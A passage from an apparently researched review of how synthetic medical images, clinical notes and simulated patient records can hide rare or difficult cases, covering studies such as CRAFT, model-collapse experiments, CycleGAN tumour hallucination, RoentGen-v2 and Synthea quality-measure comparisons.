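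A program can also rewrite an unconvincing case. In NHS England's pipeline, a language model checks whether each hospital stay is realistic and may rewrite the parts it flags, sometimes over several rounds. If a patient's appendicitis first looked like a bladder infection, this step might rewrite the record as a straightforward case of appendicitis.

### CRAFT: tuning a generator on clinical scores

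*CRAFT* (Clinical Reward-Aligned Finetuning) builds a preference for convincing images into the generator. It adapts a general image generator to skin photographs, chest X-rays, breast tissue slides and retinal photographs.

1. GPT-4o describes each real training image. It receives the diagnosis and must not add findings that do not belong to it. For an X-ray labelled "No Finding", the instructions forbid words such as "opacity" altogether.
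2. GPT-4o also writes a checklist for each disease. The one for pneumonia includes a patchy, cloud-like white area in part of the lung.
3. The generator produces an image, and a medical vision model scores it in four ways: how well it matches the description, how well it matches the checklist, how confidently a simple classifier gives it the right diagnosis, and how closely it resembles the real image.
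4. Training adjusts the generator to raise the average of the four scores. This average has a weight of 0.8, against 0.2 for the generator's ordinary training objective.

The classifier score is the most likely to cause masking. It penalises images that look realistic but "lack the feature combinations required for confident diagnosis". A real image of early pneumonia may lack them too, so the score penalises ambiguous images as well as faulty ones. The fourth score partly counteracts this by keeping the generated image close to a real one, which may itself be ambiguous.

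CRAFT's results suggest that most of its images did not become too easy to classify. The developers trained a classifier on real images, using a different vision model from the one that guided the generator. The classifier was 52% accurate on CRAFT's skin images, compared with 45% on those from the best earlier method and 67% on real ones. It was more accurate on generated images than on real ones only for retinal images, by 84% to 78%, and the earlier method had already reached 80% there.

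The developers also treat a low overall score as a sign that an image is "hallucination-like". They set the threshold so that a quarter of real images fall below it. CRAFT reduced the share of generated images below it from 87% to 52% for breast tissue and from 69% to 61% for chest X-rays. Those reductions bring the generated images closer to real ones, but pushing the share below 25% would start to remove low-scoring images of the kind that real patients produce.

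Two physicians compared chest X-rays from several methods in 100 cases and ranked CRAFT's first 67% of the time. They were told to consider whether an image fitted its target diagnosis, which may also favour textbook cases. Models trained on real images plus CRAFT's were 0.4 to 4.3 percentage points more accurate on real test images than those trained with images from the best rival method. This is evidence that CRAFT's images are useful for training, at least as measured by overall accuracy.

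The developers warn that the scoring models may have biases or gaps in coverage. They also warn that generated images may reflect those biases or contain subtle artefacts, and that people may treat the images as valid clinical evidence. They therefore call their score a proxy that cannot replace expert review.

### Filling in missing values

A gap in a medical record can carry information. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* points out that a family doctor may not order a cholesterol test for somebody who seems healthy, so a missing result can be a sign of good health. The paper also cites a study of common laboratory tests in which the time a test was ordered often predicted death within three years better than the result did.

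Many generators need complete tables, so developers first fill the gaps with estimates. A healthy patient who never had a cholesterol test now has a plausible result, and the generator learns that everybody has one. Having no missing values makes the synthetic data easier for a downstream model, but losing the clue that the doctor saw no need for a test makes them harder, and either effect could be larger.

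Developers can make synthetic records reproduce the gaps in real ones. *Synthetic Survival Data Generation for Heart Failure Prognosis Using Deep Generative Models* (2025) describes a method that marks each missing value, fills it in, generates new patients and then uses the marks to restore the gaps. The method estimates missing values from patients' other characteristics but not from whether or when they died. Using that information would put hints about the outcome in the data. The method also deletes impossible records, such as those with a systolic blood pressure lower than the diastolic. *Evidence-Conditioned Completion and Synthesis of Electronic Health Records* (Shu, Knight and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach, using a generator that distinguishes between values missing from the original record and values that the developers withheld.

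### Shared data and shared habits

A generator's training data may overlap with the data used to test a downstream model. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (Peng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses Nano Banana, a general-purpose image generator, and warns that the generator's images may resemble public benchmark images from its training data. Such leakage would inflate results on public test sets. A model trained only on generated retinal photographs detected retinal detachment with an AUROC of 0.963 on a public dataset but 0.663 on a private one. Leakage may not explain the drop, though, because the AUROC of a comparison model trained on real photographs fell slightly further, from 0.937 to 0.628.

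Language models can also share writing habits. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied this in translation, not medicine. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write test texts, translate all the texts and grade the translations. On average, each model came first in the test it had written and graded. Some of the advantage remained when an independent program did the grading, which implies that part of it came from the texts themselves.

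Xu and colleagues found that a model that writes a text together with its translation tends to avoid texts it would translate badly. They also found that each model repeats its own patterns of wording, which it handles better than other models do. These results come mostly from languages such as Bemba and Aymara, in which the models write less varied text, so both effects may be smaller for clinical notes in English.

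The post-caesarean messages could have the same problem, because GPT-4o-mini both wrote and sorted them. However, Apartsin and Aperstein report that a system based on BioBERT, a much smaller model, scored 0.97 on the same test after training on other messages from GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.98, so it may have gained little from sorting its own writing, and the messages may simply have been easy to sort.

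Quality checks are also weaker when the checker shares the writer's habits. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations*, the same language model wrote and checked each case. Cases written by Qwen, one of the models, passed at the first attempt with no violations, which the paper treats as a warning of "fluent self-approval". Apartsin and Aperstein describe a related risk in simulated consultations, where the models playing doctor and patient may "collude toward easy cases".

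### When generated data are harder

Developers sometimes make data harder on purpose, though this tests a model only on the difficulties they think to add. NHS England's pipeline can add typing errors and abbreviations to its notes. In a study of diagnosis from patients' own descriptions, Apartsin and Aperstein used a language model to add repetition and digressions to clean descriptions. The accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model, fell from 98% on the clean versions to 79% on the noisiest. Peng and colleagues edited retinal photographs to add a mosaic-like background pattern, which reduced a model's probability for the correct disease from 0.996 to 0.822.

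Data can also become harder by accident. CRAFT produced a "pneumonia" X-ray with no clear sign of pneumonia, and a test that included this image would mark a model wrong for calling it healthy. In tests written by language models, *Silencer* (2025) found that the error lowered some models' scores.

The direction of the error can differ even within one set of images. The table below shows how well classifiers trained on real images did on real images (R→R) and on generated ones (R→S). Figures are accuracies unless marked otherwise.

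| Generator | What the classifier identified | Real images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoentGen-v2 (Moroianu and colleagues) | Sex, from chest X-rays | 97% | 100% |
| RoentGen-v2 | Race, from chest X-rays | 95% | 98% |
| RoentGen-v2 | Disease, from chest X-rays (AUROC) | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| *CRAFT* | Skin disease | 67% | 52% |
| CRAFT | Disease, from chest X-rays | 51% | 38% |
| CRAFT | Type of breast tumour or lesion | 75% | 49% |
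| CRAFT | Glaucoma, from retinal photographs | 78% | 84% |

Developers therefore have to measure the direction of the error for each task. Equal scores on real and generated data do not rule out masking, because two errors can cancel out. In the heart attack example, suppose the generator omits all atypical patients but also gives 10% of its "heart attack" patients the records of healthy people. The model's AUROC would be 0.88, the same as for real patients, although the test would contain no atypical heart attacks.

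## Experiments that train on generated records and test on real patients

In experiments that train models on synthetic data and test them on real patients, results have ranged from the near-total loss of rare findings to better performance at hospitals not represented in the training data. Much of this variation comes from how the researchers made and used the synthetic data.

### Four rounds of training on synthetic text

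The most severe damage appears in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, a January 2026 study of model collapse. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on real clinical notes and used it to write synthetic ones. They then took a fresh copy of the original model, fine-tuned it only on the synthetic notes and used it to write the next set. They did this for four rounds. Because each round began with a fresh copy, any decline had to come from the data rather than from repeated fine-tuning of the same model.

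The table shows the results for 790 hospital notes and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

| Text | Distinct medical terms | Perplexity on real notes |
|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 656 | 17 |
| Synthetic, round 1 | 464 | 81 |
| Synthetic, round 2 | 379 | 214 |
| Synthetic, round 3 | 303 | 440 |
| Synthetic, round 4 | 222 | 787 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*<sub>i</sub>),

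where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th of *N* words. A model with a perplexity of 17 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely words.

In a parallel experiment on chest X-ray reports, masses, nodules and fractures had vanished from the sampled reports by the fourth round. Pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and enlarged hearts made up most of what remained.

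Generated reports got worse even when the images were real. The researchers trained a program to write reports on 9,781 real chest X-rays. It saw the same X-rays in every round but learned only from the previous round's reports. The share of reports that gave "no acute findings" for a patient with a serious abnormality rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Average detection of five serious findings fell from 80% to 8%. However, the paper's figures for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) conflict. Detection falls from 82% to 30% in one analysis and rises from 34% to 95% in another, perhaps because the second also counted phrases such as "no pneumothorax".

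An S→S test would not have revealed the problem. In a smaller experiment with 5,000 X-ray reports per round, the fourth-round model had a perplexity of 211.5 on real reports but 1.08 on its own output, which is almost perfect prediction.

Measures of vocabulary can also be misleading. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3-8B, and 1,000 records of glaucoma patients from Beijing, the number of distinct words in the notes rose from 11,195 to 37,456. But the new words were largely irrelevant to medicine, and terms for the different types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent.

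Some of the loss may come from the way the researchers drew text from the models. For GPT-2 they used a temperature of 0.7, a setting that makes likely words likelier and unlikely words rarer. If a model must choose between a rare finding with probability *p* and one common alternative, this setting changes the odds of the rare finding from *p*/(1 − *p*) to

(*p*/(1 − *p*))<sup>1/0.7</sup>.

A finding's probability would drop from 2% to 0.4% after one round and 0.04% after two, even if every model learned its training data perfectly. The X-ray program used beam search, which looks for the most probable report and so also favours standard phrases. Developers often use such settings, but the experiments cannot separate the effect of the settings from that of retraining.

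### Three remedies

The researchers tested three remedies on GPT-2 and the X-ray reports: replacing some of the synthetic reports with real ones, increasing the number of synthetic reports, and filtering the reports before training. Perplexity on real reports started at about 5.4. After four rounds, it was as follows:

| Training data in each round | Perplexity on real reports | Distinct words in the output |
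|---|---|---|
| 5,000 synthetic reports | 211.5 | 62 |
| Synthetic reports only, increasing from 10,000 to 25,000 | 346.6 | 84 |
| 25% real, 75% synthetic | 8.2 | 43 |
| 25% real, 75% synthetic, filtered | 8.1 | 93 |

More synthetic data made perplexity worse. Adding real reports lowered it a great deal, and raising their share to 50% or 75% lowered it further, to 6.8 and 6.2. But the model trained on a mixture with 25% real reports still produced only 43 distinct words, compared with about 6,000 at the start. A model can therefore regain its ability to predict real reports while the reports it writes remain nearly identical to one another.

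The filter discarded the quarter of synthetic reports that least resembled real ones, as many filters do. It also favoured the most unusual real reports, which should preserve rare content. This more than doubled the vocabulary but barely changed perplexity.

Results for synthetic X-ray images were similar but less consistent. Without real images, the share of men rose from 53% to 70% over four rounds, but it stayed at 53% when half the images were real. Including 25% real images did not reduce the shift in the range of ages. The researchers conclude that at least 50% to 75% of the data may need to be real, and that the right share probably depends on the task.

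### How closely the experiment resembles practice

The researchers describe their setting as accelerated. In practice, hospitals keep adding human-written notes, doctors can correct AI drafts, and few developers would knowingly discard all real records. The large effect of including 25% real data suggests that ordinary contamination would do much less damage to how well a model handles real text. But developers can control that share only if someone has marked which notes a program wrote.

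The first round is the closest to common practice, because many developers train on synthetic data once. Even after that round, 29% of the distinct medical terms were gone and perplexity had risen from 17 to 81. But GPT-2 was trained on only 632 real notes, and the losses would probably be smaller with a stronger generator and more data.

Even the first round of synthetic discharge summaries, generated by a model trained on real ones, needed heavy rewriting. Two physicians edited 100 synthetic summaries without knowing which round each came from. They changed 57% of the text from the first round and 88% from the third and fourth.

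### Tumours that image translation adds or removes

*Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) showed that a program that turns one type of MRI scan into another can change a diagnosis in a single translation. One such program, CycleGAN, learns from two collections of scans that need not show the same patients. A second network checks whether each translated scan looks like one from the target collection. If that collection contains no tumours, a translated scan that shows a tumour doesn't match it, so the translator learns to remove the tumour.

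CycleGAN has a safeguard, which requires that translating a scan and then translating it back should recover the original. It penalises the difference

|*f*<sub>ba</sub>(*f*<sub>ab</sub>(*a*)) − *a*|,

where *a* is the original scan, *f*<sub>ab</sub> translates it and *f*<sub>ba</sub> translates it back. But the translator can hide the information it needs for the return trip in the image. The tumour may then disappear from view and still come back afterwards.

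Cohen and colleagues varied the share of tumour scans in the target collection from 0% to 100% in 11 steps and trained three kinds of translator at each step. As the share rose, CycleGAN produced more scans with tumours from the same 300 test scans, which included healthy and sick brains. A translator trained on matched pairs of scans, with a penalty for each wrong pixel, changed the diagnosis least, but it failed on tumours when its training data contained none.

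The experiment used simulated MRI scans and a classifier with 80% accuracy in place of a doctor, so it shows how the error arises but not how often it would happen in a clinic. Cohen and colleagues advised doctors not to interpret translated scans directly. They did not discourage using such scans to enlarge a training set, but if a scan keeps the label "tumour" after the translator has removed the tumour, a model trained on it learns from a false label.

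Later work found similar errors outside translation. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) gives two examples from programs that reconstruct an MRI image from the scanner's measurements. In one, the program added a fold to a brain, and in the other, it erased the evidence of a torn knee cartilage. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025) shows a CT scan in which an image-sharpening program added two loops of bowel. The error is visible only next to a reference image made from complete measurements.

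Granstedt and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration say that such errors must be expected when the two types of scan measure very different things. A PET scan, for example, does not contain enough information to determine the matching CT scan. Such errors must also be expected when a patient has a disease that was absent from the training data. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of AI-driven MRI Motion Artifact Detection and Correction* (2025) lists several proposed remedies, including estimating a model's uncertainty and basing its training objectives on the physics of the scanner.

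### Better results at other hospitals

RoentGen-v2 provides the clearest evidence of benefit. Moroianu and colleagues trained classifiers on about 66,000 real chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, on up to 565,000 synthetic ones, or on both. They tested the classifiers on other patients from the same hospital and on four outside collections. The figures below are AUROCs averaged over the diseases.

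| Test patients | Real only | Real and synthetic mixed | Synthetic first, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH | 0.661 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| VinDr | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

Mixing synthetic X-rays into the training data made no significant difference at the original hospital but raised AUROC by at least 0.03 in three of the four outside collections. Testing only at the original hospital would have missed this benefit. Training on synthetic X-rays first and real ones afterwards improved results on every test set. With this method, a classifier needed fewer than 10,000 real X-rays to match one trained on all 66,000.

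Even classifiers trained without real X-rays did fairly well. The best scored 0.756 at the original hospital, slightly below the real-only classifier, but on PadChest it scored 0.753, above the real-only classifier's 0.721.

Two features of the experiment may explain these gains. First, although RoentGen-v2 learned its X-rays from the same hospital as the classifiers, it started from Stable Diffusion, a generator trained on general images. This gave it an outside source, without which, by Kulynych and colleagues' argument, it could not add information about other hospitals. Second, the team generated every report's findings for men and women of four racial and ethnic groups, which may have made the classifiers less likely to rely on those characteristics. The experiment does not show which of these mattered, or how synthetic X-rays compare with an equally large set of additional real ones.

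The benefits extended to most groups of patients. The team measured how often each classifier called an abnormal X-ray normal. Training first on synthetic X-rays narrowed the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates by 19.3% on average. One measure worsened on PadChest, where the gap in AUROC between the best-served and worst-served groups by age and sex widened from 0.295 to 0.315.

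Moroianu and colleagues kept each disease as common in the synthetic data as in the real data, so their results do not show whether extra synthetic cases help with rare diseases. Some of the disease labels may also be wrong, because a program extracted them from radiologists' reports.

The model collapse study found no such benefit. Adding 4,000 synthetic chest X-rays to 1,000 real ones slightly improved some diagnoses and worsened others. Training on 5,000 synthetic X-rays instead of 5,000 real ones lowered AUROC by 0.13 for lung lesions and 0.08 for fractures. The study's generator had learned from 5,534 small images without descriptions, whereas RoentGen-v2 learned from about 68,000 X-rays and their reports. This difference may explain much of the disagreement.

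A few well-chosen synthetic images may also help. Peng and colleagues trained a model to estimate people's age group from ultrasound images of the neck arteries. Adding 120 synthetic images of people aged 40 to 44, an underrepresented group, to more than 7,000 real ones raised AUROC from 0.719 to 0.747. The two scores' uncertainty ranges overlap, so the true gain may be smaller.

### Synthetic letters from an epilepsy clinic

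Synthetic text can also train useful models. In *Reproducible Synthetic Clinical Letters for Seizure Frequency Information Extraction*, Gan, Barlow and colleagues (2026) trained language models to work out from a clinic letter how often a patient has seizures. They began with ten letters from King's College Hospital in London and removed anything that might identify a patient. They then used GPT-5 to rewrite these letters around thousands of descriptions of seizure frequency and to explain how to reach each answer.

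The team tested the models on 300 real letters that two senior clinicians had checked. Two models trained on about 15,000 synthetic letters assigned 79% of the real letters to the correct category out of ten. When trained on 1,481 real letters instead, the same models assigned 76% and 74% correctly.

The synthetic letters had two advantages unrelated to realism. There were ten times as many of them, and they came with explanations and more detailed labels. When each training set had about 1,500 letters, all seven models that the team tried did slightly better after training on the real ones. The labels also mattered. The real letters were labelled only with a number of seizures per month. After training on 1,797 synthetic letters with labels of that kind, one model, MedGemma-4B, had an accuracy of 68%, compared with 74% after training on the real letters.

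The result is still just as useful to a hospital that cannot share its letters. GPT-5 wrote the collection for about £300, and having experts write explanations for 15,000 real letters would cost far more.

The team's quality check could have removed difficult cases. GPT-5 tried to recover the intended answer from each finished letter, and the team discarded the letters on which it failed. In an early trial, the check rejected complex letters disproportionately often. Yet the surviving letters were not especially easy, since five of the seven models trained on 1,548 synthetic letters scored lower on other synthetic letters than on real ones. The mix of cases may account for this, because 54% of the real letters gave no usable seizure frequency, compared with 27% of the synthetic ones, and at least one model did best on such letters.

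All the real letters came from the hospital that supplied the ten originals. How well the models would handle another hospital's letters is unknown.

### When "comparable" means equally poor

Two models can have similar scores because neither works well. Feng, Long and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers to recognise 103 rare genetic conditions from children's faces. *Synthetic Data Alone is Enough?* describes training on synthetic faces alone as "comparable" to training on real ones. The best classifier trained on synthetic faces identified the right condition in 13.3% of real photographs, compared with 15.9% for the best one trained on real faces. Guessing would be right about 1% of the time, so both had learned something, but neither was accurate enough for diagnosis.

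The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 113 photographs. If that is its size, the two classifiers' scores differed by an average of only three photographs, and most conditions had a single test patient. A test that small cannot show which conditions a classifier recognises.

The comparison also slightly favours the synthetic faces. Feng and colleagues tried five sizes of synthetic training set but had only one size of real training set. For each type of classifier, they highlighted the best result on the test photographs. Even with this advantage, the results were mixed. Accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.6% for one type of classifier and fell from 15.9% to 11.5% for another.

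Adding more synthetic faces helped only up to a point. The researchers ranked the faces by their resemblance to a typical real patient with the condition and added the closest matches first. When they increased the number of faces from about 8,000 to 10,000, accuracy fell for every type of classifier, in one case from 11.5% to 4.4%. The last faces added may have been faulty, or they may have shown unusual but realistic forms of a condition that the classifiers could not learn. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct.

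Training on "synthetic alone" still depends on real photographs, because the generator learned each condition from photographs of children who had it. The generator therefore reduces the need to share such photographs but not the need to collect them.

### Similar AUROC, different risk estimates

The clearest gap between S→S and S→R results comes from a study of the image generator Nano Banana by Peng and colleagues. They trained a pneumonia classifier on a few hundred synthetic chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.994 on 50 other synthetic X-rays but 0.792 and 0.877 on two real collections. Part of the drop may be due to ordinary distribution shift, because the first real collection included children and the synthetic patients were all adults.

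A classifier trained on the same number of real X-rays scored 0.845 and 0.908. The classifier trained on synthetic X-rays scored lower both times. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the researchers say they did not design the study to show that the two were equally good. Small flaws in the synthetic images greatly reduced performance. Nano Banana added a watermark and showed too much of the body below the chest, and AUROC on the first collection was only 0.643 before the team cropped the images.

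The classifiers also differed in ways that AUROC could not detect. Peng and colleagues checked calibration and used decision curve analysis, which asks whether acting on a model's predictions would do more good than treating everybody or nobody. Suppose doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk is above a threshold *t*. The net benefit is

(TP − FP × *t*/(1 − *t*))/*N*,

where TP is the number of sick patients treated, FP the number of healthy patients treated and *N* the total number of patients. At a threshold of 20%, four unnecessary treatments cancel out one necessary treatment.

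In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients are sick. A well-calibrated model leads doctors to treat 80 sick patients and 220 healthy ones, for a net benefit of 0.025. A second model ranks the patients in the same order, so its AUROC is identical, but it overestimates their risk. Doctors who rely on it treat 95 sick patients and 505 healthy ones, for a net benefit of −0.031, which is worse than treating nobody.

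In Peng and colleagues' study, neither kind of training data was always better on these measures. The classifiers trained on synthetic data were better calibrated than those trained on real data for kidney stones and on the first pneumonia collection, but generally overestimated risk on the second pneumonia collection and on photographs of the eye.

### Synthetic cancer patients and a real hospital

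Jang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the Applicability of Synthetic Data*, tested a public dataset of synthetic patients with colorectal cancer, made by a generator trained on data from real patients at three leading Korean institutions. They trained models on 30,683 synthetic patients to predict who would be alive seven years later, then tested the models on real patients at a fourth hospital. They compared 12 set-ups, which differed in the learning algorithm, how it handled the small number of deaths, and the measure it optimised.

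The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model identifies many of the patients who die without wrongly flagging many survivors. Guessing would score about 0.2 at this hospital. Models trained only on synthetic patients scored lower than models trained on the hospital's own patients in 10 of the 12 set-ups, and three of those differences were statistically significant. In the other two, they scored slightly higher, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

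The synthetic patients looked very different from the hospital's.

| Characteristic | Synthetic patients | Hospital patients |
|---|---|---|
| Died within seven years | 6.3% | 19.9% |
| Cancer growing around nerves | 0.7% | 29.4% |
| Adenocarcinoma, the usual type | 55.6% | 97.2% |

Growth around nerves is a well-known sign of a poor outlook, but a model that almost never sees it is unlikely to learn its importance. The generator may have masked it, or the source hospitals may have recorded it differently. Comparing the synthetic patients with the real ones from the three source institutions would help show which explanation is right, but the study compared the synthetic patients only with those at the fourth hospital.

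Further training on the hospital's own patients recovered much of the lost performance. The resulting models scored higher than hospital-only models in eight of the 12 set-ups, and four of these gains were significant. All four came from set-ups that had randomly removed survivors from the training data to balance the numbers of survivors and deaths. This left the hospital-only models with less training data, and they scored only 0.36 to 0.39. In the other eight set-ups, synthetic data changed the score by between −0.03 and +0.03, with no significant changes.

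The measured gain from synthetic data therefore depends heavily on the comparison. The best model that used synthetic data scored 0.54, compared with 0.39 for the hospital-only model in the same set-up. The best hospital-only model in any set-up scored 0.47, so a hospital that had kept its survivors' records would gain about half as much from adding synthetic data.

The evidence on predicted risks was more favourable. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), improved in 11 of the 12 set-ups, significantly in eight. These comparisons used only the 12 variables that the datasets shared, although the hospital had recorded 48. A model that used all 48 might leave less room for improvement.

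### Too few rare cases in the test set

An S→R test avoids the shared omissions of an S→S test, but it can still miss serious harm to patients who are rare in the test set. Suppose a form of a disease affects 1% of patients and the test set has 300. On average it will include three such patients, and there is a 5% chance that it will include none. If synthetic training reduces accuracy on this form from 60% to zero, overall accuracy falls by only 0.6 percentage points. With an overall accuracy of about 80%, the standard error is

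√(0.8 × 0.2/300) = 2.3 percentage points,

so the loss would disappear in the noise.

One model trained on synthetic seizure letters was 76% accurate overall but got every letter wrong in two of the ten categories, seizures exactly once a week (four test letters) and exactly once every six months (two). Failing on all four weekly letters is compatible with a true success rate of up to 60%, so the result is reason to suspect that the model does badly on these categories but doesn't prove it. The F1 score, averaged with equal weight over the categories, is 0.46. This average makes failures in rare categories easier to see, but a fifth of it depends on those six letters.

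The number of rare cases needed for a useful estimate is roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*h*²,

where *p* is the expected accuracy and *h* the acceptable margin of error. For an accuracy of 60% and a margin of 10 percentage points, *n* is 92. If the disease form affects 1% of patients, a hospital would need about 9,200 consecutive patients to find that many, or it could search its records for them. Large collections can meet this standard for many findings. Moroianu and colleagues tested on more than 137,000 X-rays, although errors in automatically extracted labels could matter most for findings with few true cases.

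A real test set can also lack difficult patients because researchers removed them, as in Hyland and colleagues' intensive-care study. In their second pneumonia collection, Peng and colleagues kept X-rays labelled "normal" or "lung opacity" and excluded those with other abnormalities. In a clinic, a pneumonia classifier would have to classify those patients too.

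## Comparisons of generated records with real care

Researchers can also look for masking without training a model. They measure how often something happens in generated records, such as a death or a missed test, and compare that rate with the rate in real care. Generated records sometimes make care look better than it is and sometimes worse, and some errors that make care look worse can still make a model look better.

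### Synthea patients and the quality of care in Massachusetts

In 2019, *The validity of synthetic clinical data* was the first study to check synthetic data against quality measures, the published statistics used to grade US hospitals and health plans. The researchers calculated four measures from the records of a ready-made population of 1.2 million Synthea patients, meant to mirror Massachusetts.

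| Measure | Synthea | Massachusetts | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to date with colorectal cancer screening | 68.7% | 77.3% | 69.8% |
| Died within 30 days of admission for a flare-up of COPD, a chronic lung disease | 0.7% | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| Had a complication after hip or knee replacement | 0% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| Had high blood pressure brought under control | 0% | 74.5% | 69.7% |

Some of the Synthea figures are uncertain. The abstract gives a screening rate of 63% (248,433 of 394,476 people), while the results section gives 68.7% (215,919 of 314,355). The COPD death rate is based on three deaths among 409 admissions. When the researchers widened the definition to all admissions of patients who had COPD, the rate rose to 5.7% in the text and 4.7% in the table, but this is not quite the same measure.

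The absence of surgical complications is unlikely to be chance, even though only 207 synthetic patients had a joint replaced. At the Massachusetts rate about six of them would have had a complication, and the probability of seeing none is

(1 − 0.029)<sup>207</sup> = 0.002.

The measure counts eight complications, and the researchers found a directly matching code in Synthea for only one of them, pneumonia.

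Synthea generated a realistic share of adults with high blood pressure, but none of the 241,311 patients ever got it under control. The researchers suspect that patients could enter the uncontrolled state but never leave it. They suggest the same explanation for obesity, which affected 62.6% of synthetic adults and 23.3% of real ones.

Not all of these errors make hospitals look better, but they could all make a model tested on the synthetic data look better, because an outcome that never varies is easy to predict. A program that predicted a smooth recovery for everyone would be right about all 207 synthetic joint replacements but would miss all 700 complications in the Massachusetts figures. A program that predicted that nobody's blood pressure would come under control would be right about every Synthea patient but wrong about three in four real ones.

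The researchers concluded that Synthea was reliable for demographics and for how often patients receive a service, but weak on what happens to them afterwards. Their real-world rates came from insurance claims, whereas Synthea imitates health records, but they thought this difference could not fully explain such large gaps. The figures are for Synthea in 2018, when it had 38 disease modules, and later versions may differ.

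### Near-perfect scores on Synthea patients

More recent evidence shows how easy prediction can be on such records. *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pham et al., 2026) compared many prediction models on real patients and also tested four of them on Synthea patients. The simplest, logistic regression, only adds up weighted patient characteristics. XGBoost combines many decision trees. TabPFN and TabDPT are large pretrained networks that predict a new patient's outcome by comparing the patient with labelled examples. The table gives the four models' AUROCs on the two Synthea tasks and on one real task, predicting urinary infections in intensive care, both at one hospital and across more than 200.

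| Model | Lung cancer, Synthea | Stroke, Synthea | Urinary infection, one hospital | Urinary infection, 200+ hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.639 | 0.919 |
| TabPFN | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.639 | 0.641 |
| TabDPT | 0.992 | 0.978 | 0.658 | 0.882 |

Pham and colleagues expected the near-perfect scores because explicit rules produce a Synthea patient's disease, so a model can often infer the diagnosis from a handful of recorded features. They call the results an "upper-bound sanity check" and do not offer them as evidence about real patients. They do conclude that, since the pretrained networks can handle Synthea's disease logic, the networks' difficulties on real records probably come from the records themselves.

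The columns show different diseases, so the gap between them does not measure how much easier Synthea is. Real tasks can also be easy. Logistic regression reached 0.984 in predicting thyroid cancer recurrence among 383 real patients.

The rankings are more worrying than the scores. On Synthea's lung cancer task, all four models score within 0.008 of one another, with TabPFN at the top. A developer who chose a model on that basis would have picked TabPFN, which did far worse than logistic regression on urinary infections across the 200 hospitals. TabPFN did beat logistic regression at predicting sepsis in the single-hospital data, but its results on the Synthea tasks did not indicate where it would perform poorly.

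### A benchmark that passed its checks

Synthetic test records can also be unrealistically empty. *Improving the Realism of Synthetic Clinical Benchmarks Under Utility Constraints*, by a team at the software company Oracle, examines a benchmark for AI agents that look for care gaps, meaning tests, check-ups or vaccinations that a patient is due for. The agents explain each gap and draft a message to the patient.

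The benchmark began with Synthea patients. Staff then acted out scenarios as clinicians in a demonstration record system, entering orders and nursing notes. The resulting data went through the same software as data from real clients. Each row pairs one patient with one measure, such as a yearly HbA1c test, which shows average blood sugar. The team calls a row actionable if it records whether the patient has met the measure.

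Evidence was missing for 79% of the patient-measure pairs the team sampled. Only 13% of rows were actionable, and 39% of patients had no actionable row. The benchmark still passed its utility checks, which required a score of at least 0.90. The lowest score was 0.925 on measures with plenty of data and 1.000 on measures with little, so the agents apparently did better with less data.

The team's examples suggest this is partly because a message that would suit almost anyone with diabetes is hard to fault for harm or omission, even if the agent has read little of the patient's record. For one diabetic patient with no test result on file, the system's message advised asking a doctor about an HbA1c test. When the team added a result of 7.2% and a due date to the record, the advice hardly changed.

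The team therefore made utility a constraint on its revisions. If *D* is the original dataset and *D*′ a revised one, the aim is to

maximise Σ *w*<sub>k</sub> Δ*r*<sub>k</sub>, subject to *u*<sub>j</sub>(*D*′) ≥ max{τ<sub>j</sub>, *u*<sub>j</sub>(*D*) − ε<sub>j</sub>} for every *j*.

Here Δ*r*<sub>k</sub> is the improvement in the *k*th measure of realism and *w*<sub>k</sub> is its weight. The *j*th utility score is *u*<sub>j</sub>, its floor is τ<sub>j</sub>, and the largest drop the developers will accept is ε<sub>j</sub>. If a score starts at 0.925, the floor is 0.90 and the largest acceptable drop is 0.01, the revised dataset must score at least 0.915.

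It was impossible to search every revision of thousands of linked rows, so the team wrote fixed rules and kept the revisions that stayed above the minimum utility score. Refinement-A turned some missing rows into definite outcomes, added test results and dates, and reworded the descriptions of the measures. After these changes, 45 of 80 test outputs contained a recommendation, down from 51. Refinement-B reworded 16 descriptions again, which raised the number to 52. For comparison, the team also built Dense Control, a deliberately crude version that filled in many more gaps but kept the original wording. It also passed the utility checks, with a lowest score of 0.917.

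### "More realistic" records that moved away from real ones

The team could also compare its datasets with summary statistics from a reference cohort of operational records. The two refinements have the same figures.

| Feature | Original | Refinements A and B | Dense Control | Reference cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing patient-measure pairs | 79.4% | 72.2% | 59.4% | 67.0% |
| Actionable rows | 12.8% | 20.1% | 33.4% | 29.9% |
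| Patients with no actionable row | 38.9% | 3.1% | 0.04% | 30.5% |
| Descriptions that start with one of the three commonest opening words | 100% | 55.6% | 100% | 100% |

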